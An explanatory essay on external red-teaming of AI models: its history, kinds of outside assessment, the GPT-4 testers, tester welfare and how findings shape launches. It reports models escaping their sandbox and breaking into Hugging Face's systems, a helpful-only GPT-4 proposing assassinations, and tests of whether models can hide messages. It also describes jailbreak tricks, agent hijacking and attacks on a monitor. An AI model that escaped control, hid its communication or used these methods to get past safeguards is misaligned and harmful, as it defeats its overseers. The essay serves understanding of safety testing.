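# External red-teaming of AI models: what it does, where it falls short, and whom it protects

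## What external red-teaming is and how it differs from evaluation and audit

Red-teaming an AI model means looking for its weaknesses by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. It is external when the people doing it are not employees of the company that built the model. OpenAI has brought in outsiders for this since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Several other AI companies have published descriptions of similar practices. The outsiders usually test a model before its release, and the company reports on their work at launch.

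People disagree about whether inviting outsiders to attack a model makes it safer or mostly makes its maker look careful. An outsider who finds a dangerous flaw before launch gives the company a chance to fix it. But the company can also cite the invitation as evidence of its care, whatever the outsiders found and however it responded, and some critics dismiss the practice as "security theater" for that reason. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because companies, journalists and testers have used "red-teaming" for several different jobs, which support different conclusions.

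### Some terms

A *model* is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers save versions of it during training, and each saved version is a *checkpoint*. Outside testers may get an earlier checkpoint than the one released to the public. A *safeguard* is any measure against harm from the model, such as the refusals it learns in training, filters on inputs and outputs, or bans on abusive accounts. Companies sometimes train a *helpful-only* version, which answers every request, to learn what the model could do for a malicious user if its refusals failed.

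A *system card* is a company document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A *safety framework* is a company's published rules on which test results require which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual framework as a two-stage process. The company first tests whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's own teams run both stages, though outsiders can contribute to either.

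### From war games to chatbots

The term "red-teaming" comes from Kriegsspiel, a board game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using teams of independent evaluators to play the attacker against classified systems.

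The military has generally used "red teaming" to mean more than breaking into systems. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a Defense Science Board report to the Pentagon, also counts devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams if their job is to challenge the organisation that set them up. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with such teams "mixed at best". Some were "captured" by the bureaucracy and lost their independence, while others were too far removed from decisions to affect them. The board's main example of success was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways an enemy might threaten American missile submarines. Its members could see the details of what they were testing and were free to criticise. They also answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who had the power to order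 fixes. An AI company that invites a red team can grant or withhold each of these conditions.

The meaning of "red-teaming" broadened again when the term was applied to AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ..." (Federal Register, 2023), often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. These flaws include discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Under this definition, testers usually use adversarial methods but don't have to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this makes it broader than most definitions in computer security, which centre on imitating an attack. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), but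 researchers still quote its definition.

Not everyone accepted the broad usage. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, quotes a cybersecurity practitioner who said that security people respond to tests for fairness or transparency with "that's not really red-teaming". Majumdar and colleagues, by contrast, argue that AI companies have made the practice too narrow, because they look for flaws in a finished model when a proper red team would have questioned the plan to build it.

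### Four jobs for outsiders, and a fifth

In a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), OpenAI acknowledged that it was using "red team" to cover stress testing and boundary testing as well. It said it was working on clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances", but would keep the familiar word for simplicity. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) introduced clearer terms, sorting outside assessments into three kinds and separating red-teaming from them.

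Red-teaming, in this narrower sense, means trying in detail to break particular safeguards and collecting data the company can use to build later tests. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers got around DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", asking for something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can be broken, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the result depends so much on the attacker's skill and persistence.

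*Probing by subject experts* draws on professional judgement. For GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and asked them to work through biological scenarios of their own. This version refused nothing, so the experts were not trying to trick it into answering. They then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI uses structured surveys to collect the experts' opinions on how dangerous the answers are.

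In an *independent evaluation*, an outside team measures something about the model by its own methods. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do without human help, is the best-known group that does this. In June 2026, METR (2026) used its own suite of software tasks to test both the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without the usual guardrails. The advantage over expert probing is that the outsiders decide what to measure and how. But the result is only as good as their methods, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the field has no common technical standards, which makes results from different evaluators hard to compare.

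In a *methodology review*, outsiders examine how a developer tested its model and need not test the model themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI's staff tried to retrain it to a dangerous level in biology or hacking, to see whether a malicious user could. The experiments needed computing infrastructure that few outsiders have, so OpenAI asked outsiders to examine them rather than repeat them. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, within a scope that it called intentionally narrow. OpenAI changed parts of the procedure in response to reviewers, and published which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the rest. Such a reviewer can catch a badly designed test, but will probably miss a mistake that shows up only when somebody runs it.

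None of these is an *audit*, which checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that the public does not have. Financial auditors check a company's books against accounting rules. AI has few such standards so far, and the Frontier Model Forum leaves auditing out of its account of third-party assessment. The closest current example may be METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, so METR had the sort of access that an auditor needs. But METR was giving its opinion of the company's reasoning, and there was no agreed standard to check the report against.

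These distinctions are recent, even at OpenAI. In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues listed expert judgement and independent assessment among the purposes of external red-teaming, and gave the example of scientists who tested how well OpenAI's o1 models developed biological protocols. A year later, OpenAI described very similar work as "different from red teaming". The term "red teaming" in a system card from 2023 or 2024 therefore does not reliably show what the external testers did.

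### The case of GPT-4

OpenAI's use of outside experts to examine GPT-4 is a good test of these distinctions, and it also caused a lot of confusion. OpenAI began recruiting the experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, including a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR. The team's leader, Beth Barnes, said in the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that OpenAI had approached the team "as part of the general red teaming program".

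The team, however, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, rather than trying to break its safeguards. OpenAI reported in the system card that the model probably could not do so yet, and called this a "preliminary model evaluation". In March 2023 Barnes wrote in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* that ARC was working with AI companies "as a third-party evaluator". An interview the same year, Barnes's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, presented her team to the public as "the group that tested GPT-4". Cars are supposed to pass crash tests, so it is easy to see why readers came to think that somebody independent was now passing or failing AI models.

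Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (May 2024) that many people in AI safety still believed that METR had ongoing access to models before release. According to Stein-Perlman, METR had evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release, in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since.

That year, Barnes told AXRP that METR had done "research collaborations, not audits". One reason was that the team had limited access to GPT-4. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question), and it never had the version that OpenAI finally released, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI had acknowledged both gaps in the system card and had written that a reliable judgement would require filling them. Another reason was that the team worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could publish only what OpenAI permitted.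 It also had no authority over the release decision and no official duty to report. Its main aim was to work out what a good evaluation would look like, rather than to police anyone, and it ran one on GPT-4 as practice.

By the definitions above, OpenAI recruited the team as red-teamers, and the team carried out an independent evaluation with less access than it needed. METR was right that this was not an audit, because there was no standard to check against and no one to whom the team could report a failure. But the public was not entirely to blame for the misunderstanding. "Third-party evaluator" sounds like an official job, and in 2025 OpenAI said it had supported "independent evaluations" since the launch of GPT-4, without mentioning how preliminary the GPT-4 evaluation had been.

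Barnes also said that before anyone should rely on METR for oversight, outside evaluators would need guaranteed access, good enough for a meaningful evaluation, and permission to disclose something about the results. METR has done far more work since then. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a dozen entries for evaluations in partnership with companies, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* still gives "to pilot third-party evaluator arrangements" as one of the reasons for this work, which suggests that METR does not regard the arrangements as settled.

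METR has also done other kinds of work. According to METR's *Updates*, in October 2026 one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another research group, finished three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That was red-teaming in the strict sense. In the same month, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Readers who are told that METR "tested" something therefore learn very little unless they also know which kind of work it did.

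### Who the outsiders are

Some external red-teamers are individual experts, like the panel that worked through biological scenarios with GPT-5. They bring knowledge that an AI company's staff may lack, though who is chosen affects what they look for. OpenAI acknowledged this about its GPT-4 red-teamers, who typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and often had advanced degrees or industry experience.

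Specialist firms do external red-teaming as a business. Irregular, a security company, published an assessment of GPT-5 in 2025 after OpenAI reviewed the text. Nonprofits such as METR do similar work. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. OpenAI also works with government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government body may be able to draw on classified knowledge, for instance about weapons, that a company cannot get elsewhere.

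Members of the public also take part, through prize challenges and open events. The landmark event is still the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, which Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever organised. Singh and colleagues observed three public events and found that people learned something about how these systems fail, but participants could only judge what a company had already built and had no say in what it built next.

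## What participants are asked to do

Company staff make most of the decisions about a red-teaming exercise before any outsider sees the model. In OpenAI's white paper, Ahmad and colleagues describe these decisions in order. They call each exercise a "campaign", meaning an effort with a defined scope to test one model or one kind of risk.

### From recruitment to final report

Staff start by choosing the areas to test. They consider early test results, the abilities they expect the new model to have, problems with earlier models and the likely uses of the product. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how. OpenAI leaves this step to its own people because they know how they built the model and have seen the first results. It brings in outsiders later to refine or expand the list, as it explained in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Outsiders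 therefore start with the company's guess about where the risks are.

That guess determines who is recruited. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it cared more about misleading pictures and biased depictions of people, so it needed different testers. In 2023 it also set up a standing pool, the Red Teaming Network, to avoid recruiting from scratch before each launch. OpenAI's (2023) call for applicants covered fields from chemistry and child safety to anthropology. Applicants needed relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, but didn't need experience with AI. OpenAI would pick members for each project, and some might work as little as five hours a year.

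Staff also decide which version of the model testers get and whether it has safeguards yet. One tester of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, told Sherwood News for *The crash test dummies for new AI models* that they received five or six versions over three months, each with specific functions to test. When versions change that often, a finding can be out of date soon after the tester writes it up.

The testers then receive instructions and access to the model. The instructions may describe the product, its known limits, its safeguards and the areas that matter most to the company. Some testers use the ordinary product, which shows them what a customer would see. Others connect their own software directly to the model so they can send prompts automatically. OpenAI has also built feedback platforms that show several answers side by side, with questions for the tester to answer.

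Testers usually report their findings on a set form, with one entry for each finding. They record the prompt and the output, or the whole conversation if the problem took several turns to appear. They also assign a category and a risk rating, and explain the rating. Some testers then get a repaired version of the model and try again. Paul Röttger, who tried to make GPT-4 produce hateful and violent text, described this cycle to the news site Sifted.

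### Open-ended and structured instructions

When OpenAI wants to learn about risks it hasn't thought of, it gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them explore the model however they like. Its email to Nathan Labenz, a GPT-4 tester, encouraged him to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products", which sounds more like a preview for customers than a safety test. Structured instructions specify which areas to test, what kind of attacker to imagine and how to present results.

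Open-ended testing is better suited to finding unexpected problems. Ahmad and colleagues report that it uncovered gaps in DALL-E 3's defences against misleading images, sexual content and pictures of self-harm. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. Someone working through a list of forbidden requests could easily have missed this, because it could happen without a forbidden request.

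Structured testing helps when a company already has a specific fear and wants to know how justified it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* describes how Anthropic tested its models for biological risk in 2023. Anthropic and its outside experts first defined the threats, the barriers that currently stop an attacker, and tasks that would show whether the model could remove those barriers. The experts then probed the model for these threats, and Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with them over six months. It also taught them how to get around the model's refusals. Anthropic reasoned that one alarming answer does little harm by itself, since an attacker would need reliable help with many tasks. A tester who moves between unrelated topics will probably find alarming answers without learning whether, together, they would give an attacker enough help.

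Microsoft used both approaches on Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4. More than 20 of its own experts first looked for as many failures as possible in the raw model. More than 50 people then tested the product in weekly sprints, each aimed at particular features and risks, and they still found new risks. This was mainly internal red-teaming, since most of the testers were employees, but it suggests that testers given a list of targets can still find other problems. None of these cases included a comparison of the two kinds of instruction on the same model with similar testers, so the size of the difference is unknown.

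### The questions testers start from

Ahmad and colleagues list more than a dozen areas of testing, each with questions that testers are supposed to help shape. A selection follows, in simpler words.

| Area | Some of the questions |
|---|---|
| Natural sciences | Does the model change what people can do, how fast, at what cost and with how much expertise? |
| Cybersecurity | Can it find and exploit weaknesses in software, or help write deceptive emails aimed at a particular person? |
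| Privacy | Can it reveal private information? |
| Medicine and law | Is it overconfident? Does it invent citations? |
| Bias and fairness | Does it treat people differently by race or religion in decisions about jobs, education or credit? |
| Use of tools | What new risks appear when it can browse the web, run code or buy things? |
| Persuasion | Is it more persuasive on sensitive topics, or more willing to form emotional attachments? |

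Testers can answer some of these questions with one clear example, such as the model revealing somebody's private address. The questions about science and cybersecurity are harder because testers have to compare what people can do with the model to what they could do without it.

In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023), Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says she spent about 10 hours on GPT-4, mostly on a version without safeguards. She wanted to know whether it was much more dangerous than something like Google. Her impression was that it wasn't "that scary", although its detailed, step-by-step answers were a little new. An expert's impression is useful, but it can't replace a rigorous comparison of how fast people could find things with GPT-4 and by other means, which nobody had done, according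 to Gaulkin.

### A finding on the form

Suppose a tester takes up the question about credit and reports on whether the model's advice changes with the applicant's name. To find out, the tester sends the same request twice, changing only the name, and repeats this 20 times.

| Part of the form | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "My customer earns £32,000 a year, owes £2,000 on a credit card and wants to borrow £8,000 for a car. Her name is Emily Clarke. What should I advise?" The second version is identical except that the name is Amina Yusuf. |
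| Output | For Emily Clarke, the model suggests comparing standard bank loans. For Amina Yusuf, it suggests borrowing less and finding a guarantor. |
| Category | Bias and fairness, credit |
| Risk rating | Medium |
| Reason for the rating | Amina Yusuf got the more cautious advice in 15 of 20 pairs and Emily Clarke in 2. A lender could repeat this across many customers, who would never see each other's answers. The rating is not high because a person still makes the decision. |

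The harm appears only when the two answers are compared. On its own, advice to borrow less may even be good, so a tester who submitted single answers would have nothing to report. Testers repeat the questions because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and a difference within one pair might be chance.

The rating is the least reliable part of the entry. Another tester might choose "high" because lending discrimination is illegal in many countries, or "low" because the model was only giving advice. When testers write down their reasons, OpenAI's staff can at least see what the disagreement is about.

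### The people who tested GPT-4

Sources differ on the size of the GPT-4 red team. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had engaged "more than 50 experts", and press reports usually say 50. The Frontier Model Forum says that OpenAI recruited 41, which is the number of testers thanked by name in the system card's acknowledgements. The larger figure probably includes experts whom OpenAI consulted but didn't name there. Beth Barnes, for instance, is not on the list, although her team at ARC tested the model. OpenAI wrote above the names that taking part was "not an endorsement" of its release plans.

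Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of these testers for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the Financial Times. They included academics, teachers, lawyers and security researchers, mostly from the United States and Europe. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model. If fifty people each worked the full 40 hours, the group put in 2,000 hours, about what one full-time employee works in a year. That isn't much time to test for risks ranging from nuclear weapons to cheating at school.

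Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, tested whether GPT-4 could help with dangerous chemistry. He connected it to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He concluded that the combination could help with more than one stage of a dangerous project, and told Murgia that there was a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry". Murgia reports that OpenAI used his findings to keep such results out of the public version.

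White's result depended partly on the tools he had added. Gaulkin wrote that it was unclear whether the weapons experts had access to similar tools. If they didn't, they were testing a less capable system than White did, which might partly explain why he was alarmed and Kahn was not. According to the podcast Latent Space, ChemCrow, a chemistry system that combined GPT-4 with other tools, later led to briefings at the White House.

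Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested whether GPT-4 could help people commit crimes. Her main point to Murgia was that any test before launch is limited, because things "behave differently once they're actually in use". She expected the risks to grow as more people used the model. She wanted a public ledger where people could report incidents, like those for consumer fraud. This would reveal problems that no recruited expert had thought to look for, though only after they had happened to someone.

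Other testers found problems that a larger team of English-speaking chemists would probably have missed, because noticing them depended on the tester's language or background. Roya Pakzad, who works on technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me".

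### Violet teaming

Aviv Ovadya, then a researcher at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, thought that OpenAI had given the testers too narrow a job. In an interview for Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023), he explained that in computer security, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. But he said GPT-4 could also damage things outside the system, such as public trust, which neither team is responsible for. He proposed "violet teaming", which would use the new technology to protect people and institutions from its effects.

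Fraud is one of Ovadya's examples. Suppose a red-teamer discovers that a model writes very convincing scam letters. The usual response is to train the model to refuse such requests. A violet team would also use the model to build a tool that recognises scam letters, and give it to the people who need protection. The tool would help even when the refusals fail, or when a scammer uses another company's model. Ovadya wanted as much of this work as possible to happen before release.

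A company can train refusals by itself, but violet teaming requires it to give outsiders early access and time to build defences. Ovadya acknowledged that companies had little economic incentive to slow down. OpenAI has since adopted something with a similar aim. It wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it could reserve the model's most sensitive cybersecurity and biology abilities for "trusted defenders".

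He also doubted that companies alone should decide what was safe enough to release, and suggested asking a representative sample of the people the technology would affect. At his suggestion, Meta had already run small citizen assemblies on climate misinformation. Under OpenAI's procedure, by contrast, testers report what they find and staff decide which behaviour is acceptable.

### Pay, secrecy and strain

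Most of the GPT-4 testers Murgia interviewed received about $100 an hour, or between $1,000 and $4,000 each in total. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) likewise describes White as "a person paid by OpenAI". Some OpenAI testers turn the money down, according to Sherwood News. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) claims that AI companies reward outside experts with prestige, free use of models or job opportunities "rather than dollars". That may be true of other partnerships, but it doesn't fit the GPT-4 team.

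Early access can be valuable in itself. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers often have research or business interests of their own and may gain an unfair lead over competitors who have to wait for the launch.

Testers usually accept a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI told applicants to its network in 2023 that their work might remain confidential indefinitely. Two of the four testers who spoke to Sherwood News asked to stay anonymous because of their agreements, and none of the testers Gaulkin contacted would describe specific tests. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a published trick for obtaining dangerous information helps anyone who wants to misuse the model. But the secrecy also means that most public accounts come from the company or from testers speaking in general terms.

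Most of the testers in the Sherwood News article said that OpenAI listened to them and fixed problems they found. One described the staff in charge as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work".

The psychological effects are harder to judge. Gillespie and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft Research, compare red-teaming with content moderation, the job of removing violent or abusive posts from social media. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from the material they viewed. Red-teamers see similar material and also have to help create it. A tester may need to think like a harasser or a trafficker, invent a plan and then judge how useful the model's answer would be. This can cause *moral injury*, the distress of acting against one's own moral code, even when the purpose is good.

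Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on red-teamers themselves, and their essay isn't an empirical study. The comparison with moderators seems to fit contractors who do this work every day much better than a professor who does it for 20 hours. Anthropic, for example, once told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". Such workers generally have less job security and less power to refuse a task than a salaried expert.

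Short assignments can be personal too. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies toxic language, told Murgia that as a queer person he had tried "really hard" to get GPT-4 to talk him into conversion therapy. The model resisted, and he didn't describe the test as upsetting. But this kind of task worries Gillespie and colleagues, who argue that asking people from marginalised groups to draw on their own mistreatment can become exploitative. Singh and colleagues raise the same concern about public exercises, asking whether the public is "a resource being used".

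The usual protections are warnings, breaks, a choice of topics and the right to decline a task. Ahmad and colleagues add mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event had therapists on call and took it as a good sign that nobody used them, but people may also stay away out of embarrassment or because they don't know help is available. Research on moderators suggests that talking to colleagues, friends and family helps a great deal. A strict nondisclosure agreement could restrict these conversations, so companies should tell testers plainly what they may discuss and with whom.

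### Practice at other companies, and since

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, in July 2026. Only half of the programme involves outside testers. The other half consists of gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on how they use the money and no required results (Microsoft, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). A group at NYU received $25,000 for research it was already doing on the long-term risks of language models (NYU, 2026). The University of Washington received the same amount (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*).

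Microsoft doesn't ask these laboratories to join a campaign or fill in a form, whereas OpenAI's testers work on a particular model and report to the company. The gifts leave researchers free to study problems that Microsoft hasn't thought of, but a laboratory's membership of EXTRA is not evidence that it has tested a Microsoft product. In the other half of the programme, which is closer to OpenAI's network, Microsoft is recruiting specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack to join its red-teaming directly.

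Microsoft also works with government testers on test methods. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) says Microsoft will develop shared data and procedures for adversarial tests with the US government. A partner who helps design a test has more influence over what the test can find than an expert who receives instructions.

In Anthropic's 2023 procedure, outside biosecurity experts helped define the threats before testing began, whereas OpenAI's staff set the first priorities themselves. Google DeepMind's example in the same Frontier Model Forum document used no outside testers. One language model wrote about 500,000 questions for another, called Gopher, and an automatic scoring system picked out the harmful replies. That is far more questions than a panel of experts could write, but only a small share of them drew offensive answers. The Anthropic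 and OpenAI examples are old for this field, and both companies may brief outsiders differently now.

OpenAI's practice has changed since GPT-4. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports red-teaming aimed specifically at advanced cybersecurity and biology, as well as feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used outside testers and an automated search for ways around its safeguards, which took more than 700,000 hours of processor time. Some human testing is also now open-ended. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI describes this as continuing work that isn't tied to any one launch.

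## How findings reach a release decision

After testers submit their forms, the company's staff decide what each finding means. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff first ask whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if so, whether the model broke it. These policies include the usage rules for customers and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. If no policy applies, staff must decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do.

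This leaves staff a lot of discretion. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and companies can disagree about what is acceptable. Testers also can't infer some policies from a single answer. A company might let its model answer a certain question but ban an account that asks it hundreds of times, so an answer that alarms a tester may be one the company intended to allow.

If staff agree there is a problem, they can retrain the model, adjust a filter or change the product around the model. They can also turn the tester's prompts into an automated test and run it on every later version. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, starting with red-teamers' prompts and using GPT-4 to write many more like them. In that product, a language model rewrites each user's request before it reaches the image generator. Another GPT-4 program therefore checked whether the language model had refused the bad requests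 or made them harmless.

The invented finding about loan advice in the previous section might go through the same steps. Staff would decide whether giving Emily Clarke and Amina Yusuf different advice breaks a rule. They could then generate thousands of similar pairs, with other names, incomes and debts, and have a second model compare the answers. The people approving the launch might see only the share of pairs in which the advice differed. The tester's reason for worrying, that customers would never see each other's answers, could easily be left out.

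An automated test also loses value if the company trains the model on the same attacks. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) found in earlier rounds of testing. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in one set of these tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the model could not pass simply by having learned that attacker's methods.

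Some findings lead to more research rather than an immediate fix. Red-teamers noticed that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish to most people. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a message so that another model could recover it.

### Who approves a launch

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety policy, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

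OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI introduced these rules after models it was testing escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The company says that the advisory group "may" review the conclusions, so it is unclear how often the group does.

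Outside testers supply evidence to this process but have no vote in it. For example, the experts who scored GPT-5's help with biological scenarios contributed to what OpenAI calls the overall assessment for deployment. We can't tell from that description how much their scores counted or what score would have stopped the launch.

After an outsider reports a finding, staff may record it and do nothing more, change a safeguard, or change whether or when the model ships. Companies can truthfully say that the finding "informed" the launch in any of these cases.

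### Findings that changed a safeguard

Most of the well-documented successes are repairs, such as OpenAI's fix for DALL-E's "visual synonyms" before launch. This kind of finding is probably the easiest to act on. The testers could show exactly what went wrong, nobody at the company wanted the product to do it, and staff could fix it without cancelling the launch.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more complicated repair. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system worked. Its team later attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. At first the flaws seemed useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. The team bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants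 instructions that the AI agent mistakes for legitimate ones.

The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly, within one business day of hearing about them, but the product was already on sale. CAISI's early access had not kept the flaws out of the launch, so the case is better evidence for continued testing than for testing before release.

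The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more opportunity to affect a launch. It began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards two months before the release of ChatGPT Agent and three months before that of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous content. The problems included settings that let harmful material in or out without any moderation. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on many forbidden requests). It set off many warnings while developing one, and an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

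OpenAI says that AISI considered the safeguards "substantially strengthened". The repeated attacks make this more convincing than a single round of testing would, because AISI could check whether the repairs worked. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reported problems remained when either product launched, or whether any of them delayed a launch.

### Findings that staff recorded

After the gpt-oss review, OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of the advice it received. Recording outside advice this way lets readers dispute the company's reasoning, which they can hardly do when a company says only that it "considered feedback".

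Red-teamers rarely get such a detailed reply. The best-known account of what can happen instead comes from Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 in 2022 and went public in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He told the story in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and in a podcast that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, rebroadcast with a new interview. He didn't think he had got Altman fired. Nearly everything known about the episode, including OpenAI's side, comes from Labenz.

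### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

Labenz worked at Waymark, a small company that used OpenAI's models to make video advertisements. In August 2022 he received access to the unreleased GPT-4 as a customer. He was so struck by it that he asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI invited him to the red team. He dropped his other work and tested the model without pay for two months, about 80 hours a week by his own estimate.

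Labenz thought the red team was poor. He wrote that only half of the roughly 30 participants were active. Many didn't know how to get good answers from a language model. One reported "no improvement over GPT-3", which Labenz was sure was due to the tester's prompts rather than the model. OpenAI's staff gave little guidance and told testers not to run benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. Labenz worked through individual benchmark questions by hand.

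The first version he tested was helpful-only. When he played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down, it eventually suggested assassinating people in the field, named targets, and gave reasons. He didn't conclude from this that GPT-4 was too dangerous to release. He thought its abilities were too limited for even this version to help anyone cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI told him that it would not release the model in that form.

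A later version that OpenAI labelled "safety" changed Labenz's view of the project. Staff told the testers to expect it to refuse every unsafe category of request. It did refuse when he asked directly how to kill as many people as possible. But when he added a few words to the prompt, as if the model had already agreed to help, it answered. He says every simple trick of this kind worked. OpenAI's staff replied that they couldn't reproduce the problem, and he sent them screenshots.

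Labenz then asked whether OpenAI had set conditions the model must meet before launch, and what it would do if a more powerful successor proved just as hard to control. Staff said they couldn't discuss this with testers. He told them he supported launching GPT-4, because its benefits would greatly outweigh its harms, but that the next generation might be too dangerous without better controls. He also warned them that he felt obliged to tell somebody more senior. As he remembers it, they didn't encourage him or tell him not to.

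Labenz consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board rather than the press. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, which astonished Labenz, who had been using it for two months. He urged the board member to try the model and to investigate whether the company's controls were keeping up with its models' abilities.

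Another red-teamer had meanwhile told OpenAI about his conversations. The staff running the project called him to a video meeting and removed him from the red team for talking to people outside the company. The board member also made inquiries, then wrote to him that he had been guilty of "indiscretions" and that the matter would now stay inside OpenAI.

OpenAI had an understandable reason to object, because Labenz had described an unannounced product to people who had no right to know about it. He believes the tester who reported him feared such talk would speed up a race between AI companies. But OpenAI staff had also refused to tell him anything that might have reassured him, and the programme offered no approved way to take a concern higher. The Navy's submarine red team, by contrast, answered to a senior official outside the programme it was testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier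 AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends clear escalation mechanisms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. With such mechanisms, a tester in Labenz's position would know whom to approach and what that person had to do.

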